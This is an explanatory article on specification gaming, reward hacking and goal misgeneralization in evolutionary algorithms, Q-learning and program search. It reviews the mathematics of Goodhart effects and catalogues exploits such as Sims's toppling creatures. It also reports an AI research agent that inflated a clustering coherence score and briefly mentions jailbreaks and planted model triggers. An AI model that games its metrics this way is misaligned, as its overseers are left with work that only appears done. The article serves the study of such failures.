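# Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in evolutionary search, tabular reinforcement learning and program search

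## How these learners work, and two ways they miss the intended goal

In specification gaming, a learning system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the system behaves as intended in training but acts competently towards a different goal in new conditions. Both terms come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Most recent writing on them concerns neural networks, which consist of many numerical weights that training adjusts gradually and that people can rarely interpret by inspection.

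Simpler learners, many of them older, fail in similar ways. Since the 1960s engineers have imitated natural selection to design things, and others have trained agents that store everything they learn in a table of numbers. These systems bear on a dispute about whether the failures come from optimisation itself, careless tests and simulators, or the opacity of trained networks. If a system contains no neural network, the opacity of neural networks cannot explain its failure. But this reasoning only works if the system really lacks the suspected cause, and several famous systems have features that people assume they lack. Evolved robots, for example, often use neural networks as controllers.

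### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, lists three conditions for evolution in any medium: replication, variation and selection. An evolutionary algorithm is a search that meets all three on a computer.

Suppose an engineer uses an evolutionary algorithm to find a stable gait for a legged robot. Each candidate is a list of numbers, its genome, which sets how a controller moves the legs. In each generation, the algorithm copies the genomes of the parents selected from the last one and varies the copies. Mutation changes a few numbers at random, and crossover, an optional step, joins part of one parent's genome to part of another's. A simulator then runs each new controller, and a fitness function scores it automatically, for example by the distance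 the robot covers before it falls. The algorithm uses these scores to select the next parents. It might keep the best twenty of a hundred, or draw parents by lottery with better odds for higher scores. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the computing budget runs out.

The selection step uses only one number per candidate, its score. A controller that covers a long distance by a means the engineer would have rejected scores as well as one that covers the same distance in an acceptable way, so its genome spreads.

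Some systems have no explicit fitness function. Digital organisms, for example, are self-copying programs that compete for processor time or memory, and the ones that copy themselves fastest come to fill the machine. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution with an explicit fitness function to horse breeding, and evolution without one to natural selection. Researchers mostly use digital organisms to study evolution, so the designer's intended goal is less clearly defined than it is for a robot.

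Genetic programming runs the same cycle with computer programs as the candidates. It usually represents each program as a tree. For example, the formula *x* × *x* + *x* has a plus sign at the root, a multiplication on one branch and *x* on the other. Mutation replaces a branch with a random new one, and crossover swaps branches between two parents. To score a program, the algorithm runs it on inputs with known answers and adds up the errors. If the test inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with answers 0, 2, 6 and 12, the formula above and a program that only stores those four answers both get a perfect score.

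### Gradients, and what evolution strategies use instead

Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network. Each slope measures how fast the score would change if that weight moved slightly from its current value and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats the process.

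The procedure needs a score that varies smoothly with the weights, and a chain of known formulas connecting the two. Many tasks provide neither. A simulator may be a sealed box that returns only a result, and a robot that either falls or stays up produces a score with jumps in it. One remedy is the method of finite differences, which changes a parameter by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and measures what happens:

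$$f'(x) \approx \frac{f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

In its naive form the method perturbs each parameter separately, which is hopeless for a large network.

Evolution strategies perturb all the parameters at once. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this update to train networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games:

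$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters at step $t$. The algorithm makes $n$ noisy copies of it. For copy $i$, it draws a list of random numbers $\epsilon_i$ from a normal distribution, multiplies them by the noise size $\sigma$, and adds them to $\theta_t$. It runs each copy and records the score, $F_i = F(\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i)$. Then it adds up the noise lists, weighting each by its score so that noise that led to a higher score counts for more. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the parameters move.

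In a toy case with one parameter $\theta$, the score is 1 if $\theta$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ starts at −1. The slope there is zero, so a gradient method would not move $\theta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and noise draws of 1.5, −1.5, 0.4 and −0.4, the four copies are at 0.5, −2.5, −0.6 and −1.4, and only the copy at 0.5 scores 1. The sum of the noise draws weighted by score is 1.5. Dividing by four gives 0.375, so $\theta$ moves to −0.625, which is closer to the region where the score is 1.

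This method never differentiates the score or the network, but its update does estimate a gradient, that of the average score over the cloud of noisy copies. Salimans and colleagues describe this average as a blurred version of the original objective. In the toy case, the blurred score at −1 is about 0.16 and rises with a slope of about 0.24. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) makes the general point that the averaged objective has derivatives even where the fitness function is discontinuous.

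An evolution strategy optimises the average score across its cloud of copies, which is slightly different from the score its designer wrote. The average can be high even when the centre of the cloud scores badly. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed this in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, using a two-parameter landscape shaped like a hill with a zero-score hole at its summit. With a noise size of 0.16, the centre settled in the hole, the worst spot in the neighbourhood, because most of the copies around it landed on the high ring. With a noise size of 0.002, the cloud stayed close to the edge of the hole, much as an ordinary gradient follower does. A plain genetic algorithm only copies winners, without forming such an average or estimating a slope.

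*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same update to language models with up to eight billion parameters. It used 30 noisy copies per step, while earlier work on much smaller networks used 10,000 or more. The procedure runs the model and scores its answers, without a backward pass.

### Q-learning with a table

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward: an agent acts, receives a number, and adjusts. In the tabular kind the agent keeps one stored value for each combination of state (the situation it is in) and action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known method for filling in the table. After each move it changes one entry:

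$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The agent takes the action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The term $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is the highest value stored for any action $a'$ available in $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The revised estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the error is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, and the entry rises by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, to 2.35.

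The error in the square brackets, the gap between an old estimate and a slightly better informed one, takes the place of a gradient here. The update can be written as a gradient step on the squared error of that one entry, with the new estimate treated as a constant. However, it does not use the slope of the agent's total reward, and changing one entry does not directly alter its neighbours. In a neural network, changing one weight can shift the output in every state at once.

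In a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, the table has 100 entries, and anyone can look up the agent's preferred move in each square. The table is less informative about why the agent prefers that move, because each entry combines all expected future reward, whatever its source.

### Three properties that come apart

A learner can have any of three separate properties: its search uses no gradient, its result contains no neural network, and people can read its result. People often treat these as one property when they describe all these learners as the simple, transparent alternative to neural networks trained by gradient descent. The table below adds an ordinary deep reinforcement learner for comparison.

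| Type of learner | What guides the search | Neural network in the result? | Can people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm evolving a robot controller | Selection by score | Often | Rarely, if it is a network |
| Evolution strategies on a network | Estimated gradient of an averaged score | Yes | Rarely |
| Genetic programming | Selection by score | Normally no | Often, if the program is short |
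| Evolved electronic circuit | Selection by score | No | Sometimes not |
| Tabular Q-learning | Error in one stored value | No | Yes, if the table is small |
| LLM-guided evolution | Selection by score, on changes that a language model proposes | Not in the program, but the proposer is one | Usually |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Gradient | Yes | Rarely |

The search method and the form of the result are separate choices. In their evolution-strategies paper, Lehman and colleagues trained the same walking controller, a network with about 167,000 weights, separately with evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and a gradient method. If the genetic algorithm's version had learned a bizarre gait, that would have been evidence against the idea that gradients are to blame, but it would have provided no evidence about the role of opacity.

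An evolved circuit contains no neural network, but its wiring may still make little sense to an engineer, because selection acts on whatever the physical chip does, including electrical effects that circuit diagrams don't record. Short evolved programs are easier to read, but genetic programming tends to accumulate code that does nothing, which can make long programs tedious to follow.

LLM-guided evolution is the newest of these methods and the hardest to classify. A language model, itself a neural network trained by gradient descent, proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator selects among them. Qiu and colleagues list the use of language models as evolutionary operators as a popular direction in current research. The output is ordinary source code, but the model that generates it is very hard to interpret, and a failure of such a system is poor evidence about learners without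 networks.

### Telling the failures apart

Specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. That height was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stood in for what the designers wanted.

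Many writers call the same thing reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) treat goal misgeneralization as a failure of robustness in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal even though the specification was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward, 10 points, comes from touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand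 end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In goal misgeneralization, a learner remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, whereas in capability failure it stops working. Langosco and colleagues counted the two separately. They classed an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and as failing in capability if it died or got stuck before reaching either. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization.

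Their formal definition turns "competently pursues" into a comparison of two explanations. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions in one run. Then

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The left-hand quantity is the probability of that record if it came from an agent optimising a reward function $R$, averaged over many possible reward functions with prior weights $\eta_{\rm agt}$. The right-hand quantity is the probability if the record came from a device $d$, a fixed way of responding that nobody optimised for anything, averaged in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the left-hand quantity is larger on average. The comparison needs only behaviour, so it applies to a table or a rule set as readily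 as to a network. The result also depends on the priors. "Always go right" is a simple device, so someone who gives simple devices a lot of prior weight will attribute goals to fewer policies.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. When both hold, whether the learner pursues the proxy or the intended goal depends mostly on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit its training equally well.

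Two questions are enough to sort most cases. The first is whether the behaviour was already unwanted in training. If it was, and it scored well, the case is specification gaming. If it was not, the second question is whether the behaviour is still competent in the new conditions. If it is competent but directed at the wrong goal, the case is goal misgeneralization. If it is incompetent, the case is capability failure.

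In an invented example, an engineer evolves a set of if-then rules for a cart that waters plants in a greenhouse, and the fitness function adds up the readings of moisture probes in the soil. The winning rules make the cart pour its water straight onto the probes, and the plants wilt. This is specification gaming because the behaviour was unwanted from the start.

The engineer replaces the score with one that measures the health of every plant and evolves a new cart, and the plants thrive. In this greenhouse, the dry beds all happen to lie along the south wall. When the cart is moved to a building where the north beds are dry, it steers around unfamiliar obstacles and refills itself on time, but it waters the south beds while the north beds die. Nothing was wrong in training and the cart kept its skills after the move, so this is goal misgeneralization. If the cart had instead driven into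 a wall because the new floor was slippery, that would have been a capability failure.

A system can fail in both ways at once. Suppose the first cart, which waters probes, moves to a greenhouse where the probes are in different places, but it keeps watering their old locations. It has then both gamed its specification and misgeneralized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explicitly allows for such double failures, in which designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then also generalizes badly.

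Writers also draw the border between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in different places. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, meaning that several goals fit the training data and differ only on new data. The second greenhouse score was underspecified in this sense, because "water the dry beds" and "water the south beds" earned the same marks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes many misspecified goals to underspecification as well. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their standard a greenhouse with all its dry beds on one side is also a flaw in the specification. Asking whether the behaviour was unwanted in training avoids most of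 this disagreement, because the question is about what the system did, not whose fault it was.

Deciding whether a solution is "unwanted" still takes judgement. An unexpected solution can be a loophole or a welcome discovery, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to distinguish the two. The judgement is hardest for programs. The evolved program that stores four answers gives correct output on every training case, so someone who looks only at outputs would find nothing unwanted until it failed on a new input, and would then record a capability failure. Someone who reads the code would call it specification gaming from the start. The classification depends on whether "behaviour" includes the way a program gets its answers. For a designer who wanted a general method it surely does, so the stored answers are a case of specification gaming.

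## Three views of what the failures show

People who agree that a case is specification gaming can still disagree about what caused it, and so about what would prevent the next one. Writers on AI alignment offer three main explanations. According to the optimisation view, the cause is the search for a high score, because any strong enough search will find ways to score highly without achieving the purpose. According to the faulty-test view, the cause is a particular test or simulator that was carelessly written and can be repaired. According to the opacity view, the real difficulty lies in neural networks, because they are produced by training and nobody can interpret the result.

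All three can be partly true, and some writers hold two of them.

### The optimisation view

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. A researcher who develops algorithms wants an agent that reaches the stated objective by any route, so finding a clever loophole is a good sign. It becomes a problem when someone needs the intended result, such as a stack of blocks. They infer that a better algorithm can produce a worse outcome. If the specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may only get close to the intended solution, while a strong one finds an intricate alternative that scores higher. Correct specification therefore matters more as algorithms improve.

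Lehman and colleagues observe that in evolutionary computation, exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. For example, if a creature's fitness is the greatest height its centre of gravity reaches, being tall takes much less coordination than jumping. A search that starts from random candidates tends to reach simple solutions first. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select.

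### Picking the best of a thousand

A short calculation illustrates the core of the optimisation view. Suppose an engineer generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a true value $V$, which the engineer cares about but cannot see, and a score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is an error. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

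The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The winning score is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. The expected true value behind a score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u=\frac{u}{2}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of true value and error. They are equal here, so half of a high score is merit and half is luck. The winner has a true value of about 2.3. An engineer who could see true value directly would have picked a candidate worth about 3.2.

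| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between score and true value widens as the search grows and as the score gets noisier. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the top score among 1,000 candidates is about 10.3, of which only about 1.0 is true value.

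The calculation does not depend on how the engineer produced the candidates or what they are made of, so it applies equally to robot gaits, circuits and programs, with or without a neural network. But it describes only a single round of selection. An evolutionary algorithm breeds each generation from the winners of the previous one, so its candidates are not independent draws.

The result is also too mild to support the optimisation view. The winner's true value is lower than its score, but it is still much higher than a random candidate's, and more search keeps raising it. This is not gaming, where a high score goes with a useless or unwanted result. For that to happen, the error has to be worse than independent, normally distributed noise.

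### Four types of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking its purpose once people optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that go by that name.

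The calculation above is an example of *regressional* Goodhart. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for the metric also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls this type the easiest to beat because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. An engineer who knows the variances of the goal and the noise can halve every score and predict the winner's true value correctly, but the same candidate still ranks first. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

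In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into conditions where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the metric was a simplification that fitted only the ordinary range, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes past some threshold $a$:

$$G=\begin{cases}M+x & \text{where } M\le a\\ M+y & \text{where } M>a\end{cases}$$

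Here $G$ is the goal, $M$ the metric, and $x$ and $y$ are different offsets. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. Physics simulators often have similar thresholds, because their approximations work for ordinary movement but fail for very fast movement. A fitness function that rewards speed steers the search towards speeds at which the simulator is wrong. The designer may get little warning, because the simulator seemed accurate at ordinary speeds.

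*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on a system breaks the link between metric and goal. Wind speeds may predict where a windmill will do well, but building many windmills in one place changes the wind. The most direct form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises test grades without teaching anything. The hypothetical greenhouse cart did much the same thing when it poured water onto its moisture probes.

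The last type, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires a second agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. It is doubtful that an evolved organism could count as such an agent.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects require only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant list evolutionary selection as one form of that pressure. An evolutionary algorithm with an inexact fitness function is therefore bound to show the regressional effect. It will also show the extremal effect, which looks much more like gaming, only if the search can reach a region where a high score no longer serves the intended purpose.

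### How large the errors can get

Suppose the calculation is changed so that the score is exactly right except for a simulator bug, which one candidate in 1,000 triggers and which adds 100 points. With 10 candidates, the winner's true value averages about 1.5, and with 100 it averages about 2.3. Enlarging the search to 1,000 candidates lowers the average to about 1.4, because there is then a 63% chance that at least one candidate triggers the bug, and any that does outscores all those that don't, regardless of true value.

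With 10,000 candidates, the search almost always includes several that trigger the bug. They all gain the same 100 points, so the one with the highest true value wins, and the winner's average true value recovers slightly to 1.5. That recovery depends on the bug having a fixed size. If errors vary in size without an upper limit, the candidate with the most extreme error wins.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They call an error heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, if $\bar F(x)$ is the probability that the error exceeds $x$, then $e^{sx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit for every positive $s$. Their theorem models optimisation as keeping only candidates whose score passes a threshold $t$, and then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of true value, satisfies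 a slightly stronger version of the heavy-tail condition and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

Candidates chosen for enormous scores are then, on average, no better than candidates chosen at random. A very large sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is usually due to one of them being extreme. Here that one is the error, and a large error carries no information about true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the independent error is light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and true value has no ceiling, expected true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises. They wrote about language models tuned on human feedback, but the theorem assumes nothing about the learner.

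In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure does not advance the goal, from a strong one, under which it damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

Light tails offer less protection than the bell-curve case suggests, because real errors are rarely independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which true value is standard normal and the score is exact except for candidates with true value between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal noise with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling candidates, when their noise is large and positive. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true value at 0, but the calculation seems to give 1, because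 candidates near the top of the middle band need slightly less noise to pass a high threshold. With either limit, more selection eventually stops helping.

The optimisation view also has a clear boundary. Suppose that for every possible candidate the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. If $a$ is the candidate with the highest score and $b$ is the best candidate in truth, then

$$V(a)\ge U(a)-\varepsilon\ge U(b)-\varepsilon\ge V(b)-2\varepsilon$$

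and the winner falls short of the best by at most $2\varepsilon$, however strong the search. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses the difference between an error with a known bound across all feasible policies and an error that merely looked small on tested examples. Optimisation can reach policies far from anything the designer tested, and the error there may be much larger.

The claim that any strong search will find the gap between a score and the intended goal holds only if the score has large errors somewhere and the search can reach them. People who hold this view expect realistic tasks to meet both conditions. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues on how rarely a proxy is safe across all policies is relevant to the first condition.

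Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case but distorts tasks in which extreme outcomes matter, such as trading stocks. A bounded score can also produce ties, as between the correct formula and the program that stores four answers, and the search then cannot use the score to pick the better candidate.

### The faulty-test view

An engineer could read the same anecdotes as a list of bugs. Each exploit came from something specific that a person had written, and in many cases that person then fixed it. No single author makes this whole argument, but the repairs support it.

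Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, found that some scored well on ground speed by growing tall and toppling over. He let each creature's initial stance settle before the simulator began to reward motion, which removed the exploit. He also fixed errors in how the simulator handled fast movement and collisions. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures then evolved many interesting ways of moving that broke no physical laws. In another experiment, researchers wanted networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but they presented food and poison in strict alternation. The networks evolved to follow the alternation instead. Randomising the order solved the problem.

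GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for buggy software, also exploited several weaknesses in its test suites. In every case Lehman and colleagues describe, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours.

The faulty-test view adds that the systems in these stories have no goals. A tower of blocks that falls forward has no concept of speed and no aim that conflicts with its designer's. It exists because its ancestors scored well. On this view, "gaming" is a figure of speech, and an argument from a falling tower to an AI system that knowingly works against its makers is incomplete.

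Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, concedes much of this. He writes that practitioners usually solve such problems iteratively, by trying an intuitive fitness function, getting a surprise that makes sense only in hindsight, and patching the function. One can see the failures as the experimenter's mistakes, and in simulation they may waste little more than time and effort.

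Among writers on alignment, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose come closest to this attitude. In their essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes (2023) criticises the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Their argument is about how much control developers have over neural networks, so it supports the faulty-test view only indirectly. If developers can adjust a trained system as they please, a gamed score is another fault they can correct.

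But a patch may simply open the way to another exploit, as Lehman points out in his chapter. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and when he replaced a height score that rewarded static towers, the next population found a way to exploit the new score. A team of physicists patched an energy model for carbon after evolution placed every atom at the same point. The next run broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Charles Ofria needed more than one repair for a test meant to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. The first only reduced the organisms' evasion of the test, but a later one worked.

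Suppose the engineer in the toy example fixes the common simulator bug, and only one candidate in 10,000 triggers a remaining one. A search through 1,000 candidates now has about a 10% chance of hitting a bug, down from 63% before the fix, but a search through 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance again. Patching works as long as engineers fix bugs faster than larger searches find new ones. The faulty-test view assumes that they usually will, while Krakovna and colleagues worry that they may not.

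They also argue against dismissing simulator bugs as a peculiarity of simulators. One simulated robot, meant to walk, learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In their account, the underlying problem was a false assumption about the simulated physics, which the designers may never have put into words, and the bug was incidental. Someone who sets an AI system to manage real traffic might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Designers will make more assumptions like this when tasks are too complex for them to consider in full.

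*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to improve a system for grouping items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found it could raise the coherence score by allowing many more, smaller clusters, until the deep levels of the hierarchy held single items and were useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added another metric, but in 15 runs totaling more than 150 iterations, the system never met all three usability criteria at once. They concluded that the conflict between the criteria was structural and that tuning would not remove it. The agent exploited a flaw in a metric, which fits the faulty-test view, but closing the exploit did not produce a working specification.

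Iteration also depends on somebody noticing the failure before it does damage. In simulation, a bad candidate wastes only a few seconds of computing. Lehman points out that robots evolving in the physical world could hurt people nearby while the experimenter is still debugging the fitness function.

### The opacity view

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of modern AI follow from its opacity. Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses, so even its developers can rarely say why it gave a particular answer. If they could see how it produced its answers, many worries about AI would be easier to settle.

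*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains the weakness of judging a system mainly by testing it. Testers can find examples of bad behaviour, but finding none does not show that none exist. In the extreme case, someone could plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect in a model. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its precautions within a day. An autonomous car that drives a million miles without human intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but only in the conditions of the test. If other drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars, the estimate may no longer hold.

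They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They think that understanding a network's internal parts could support stronger assurances than testing alone, much as engineers calculate a machine's reliability from that of its components. For example, if two redundant parts fail independently, each at most once in a thousand uses, both fail together at most once in a million. For the strongest guarantees, they propose a different approach that uses a mathematical model of the world, an explicit safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

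Dalrymple and colleagues base their case on more than opacity. Their summary of the AI safety problem begins where the optimisation view does, with the difficulty of specifying a complex task without leaving a substantial gap between what designers specified and what they intended. They list separately the danger that a system fails to internalise a correctly specified goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also combine the two views in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, and argue that optimising for one thing tends to produce a system that wants something else. They cite natural selection as evidence, though whether it supports their argument is disputed.

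The opacity view has a strong and a modest form. The strong form holds that opacity causes the failures, because people who cannot see what they are building end up with systems that have the wrong goals. A single clear case of the same failure in a learner whose workings people can read would count heavily against it. The modest form holds that any learner may fail, and that opacity hides the failure until it is too late to fix easily. Cases from simple learners are weak evidence against this form and may even support it. A researcher who sees a creature topple over on screen knows at once that something has gone wrong, while a network that has learned the wrong goal can appear to behave well until conditions change.

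Pope and Belrose reject the premise and describe AIs as "white boxes", since developers have access to every weight. *quick takes on ai is easy to control* replies that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside. It sees access to the weights as a reason for hope, but one undermined by the slow pace of interpretability research. The disagreement is partly about which sense of transparency matters. A training algorithm can adjust the weights if it has access to them, but a person who wants to know what the system will do in a new situation also needs to understand how it works.

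### Where the views part

The views differ in what they lead one to expect on five questions.

| Question | Optimisation view | Faulty-test view | Opacity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does gaming occur whatever the learner? | Yes, if the search is strong and the score inexact | Only where the test or simulator is poor | Probably, but visible gaming is the easier problem |
| Are the famous cases representative? | Yes, and many more go unreported | No, people retell the funniest exceptions | Little depends on it |
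| Do wrong goals arise without neural networks? | Yes, if several goals score equally well in training | No, such systems have no goals | No in the strong form, possibly in the modest form |
| Does it help if people can read the result? | It helps them notice gaming, but does not stop it | Somewhat, though better tests matter more | A great deal |
| Does the search method matter? | Mainly through how strong it is | Much less than the quality of the test | Yes, if it yields something nobody can read |

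Two of these views can become unfalsifiable. Whenever a search solves the task as intended, supporters of the optimisation view could say the search was too weak, so strength needs a separate measure, such as the number of candidates evaluated. Supporters of the faulty-test view could blame every exploit on carelessness, because almost any exploit looks like carelessness once somebody has explained it. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias for this reason. A fair test of that view would be to judge whether competent people, working before the result was known, could have closed the loophole with reasonable effort.

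The answer to the last question also affects how far evidence about one kind of learner applies to another. Byrnes argues that nearly all of Pope and Belrose's essay would have to be discarded if future AI were trained in a substantially different way from current language models. Drawing conclusions about language models from genetic algorithms calls for the same caution. Lehman leaves open whether evolutionary methods raise different safety concerns from mainstream machine learning, either because they do not formally follow gradients or because some optimise no explicit objective.

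## Evolved creatures, designs and digital organisms that met the score and missed the purpose

Researchers have applied evolutionary algorithms to simulated bodies, lenses, molecules, electronic circuits and self-copying programs. Many of these cases involve no neural network, so researchers can use them to check whether specification gaming occurs regardless of the type of learner.

In some cases the score measured the wrong quantity, and in others the quantity was reasonable but the simulator computed it wrongly. Sometimes a design broke a requirement that any expert would have taken for granted but nobody had written into the score.

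### Scores that measured the wrong quantity

Karl Sims built his virtual creatures from rigid blocks connected by joints. The genome described both the body and a small network that drove the joints, so the two evolved together. He typically used populations of 300, let a fifth survive each generation, and ran evolution for 50 to 100 generations. He hoped the creatures on land would evolve limbs or snakelike motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, fitness was a creature's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds.

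Instead he got the toppling towers, which scored well because falling moved their centre of mass sideways. If a stiff tower 20 metres tall topples without its base slipping, its centre of mass starts 10 metres above the base and ends up 10 metres to one side, so its average ground velocity over ten seconds is 1 metre per second. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, provided it finishes falling in time, and no joint has to move. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further.

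Anyone who watched the simulation could see the problem, and Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers a reel of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating. Sims fixed the problem by running each simulation without friction or joint forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then starting to measure. Towers collapsed before measurement began, so they gained no score from their height. Later populations shuffled, hopped and crawled like inchworms. Some only wagged an appendage in the air to rock themselves forward, which Sims accepted as walking in a loose sense of the word.

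Peter Krčah used a different simulator to breed creatures that would jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but some runs produced tall, static towers. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a motionless tower 30 centimetres tall scores 15 centimetres, compared with about 14.5 for the jumping creatures.

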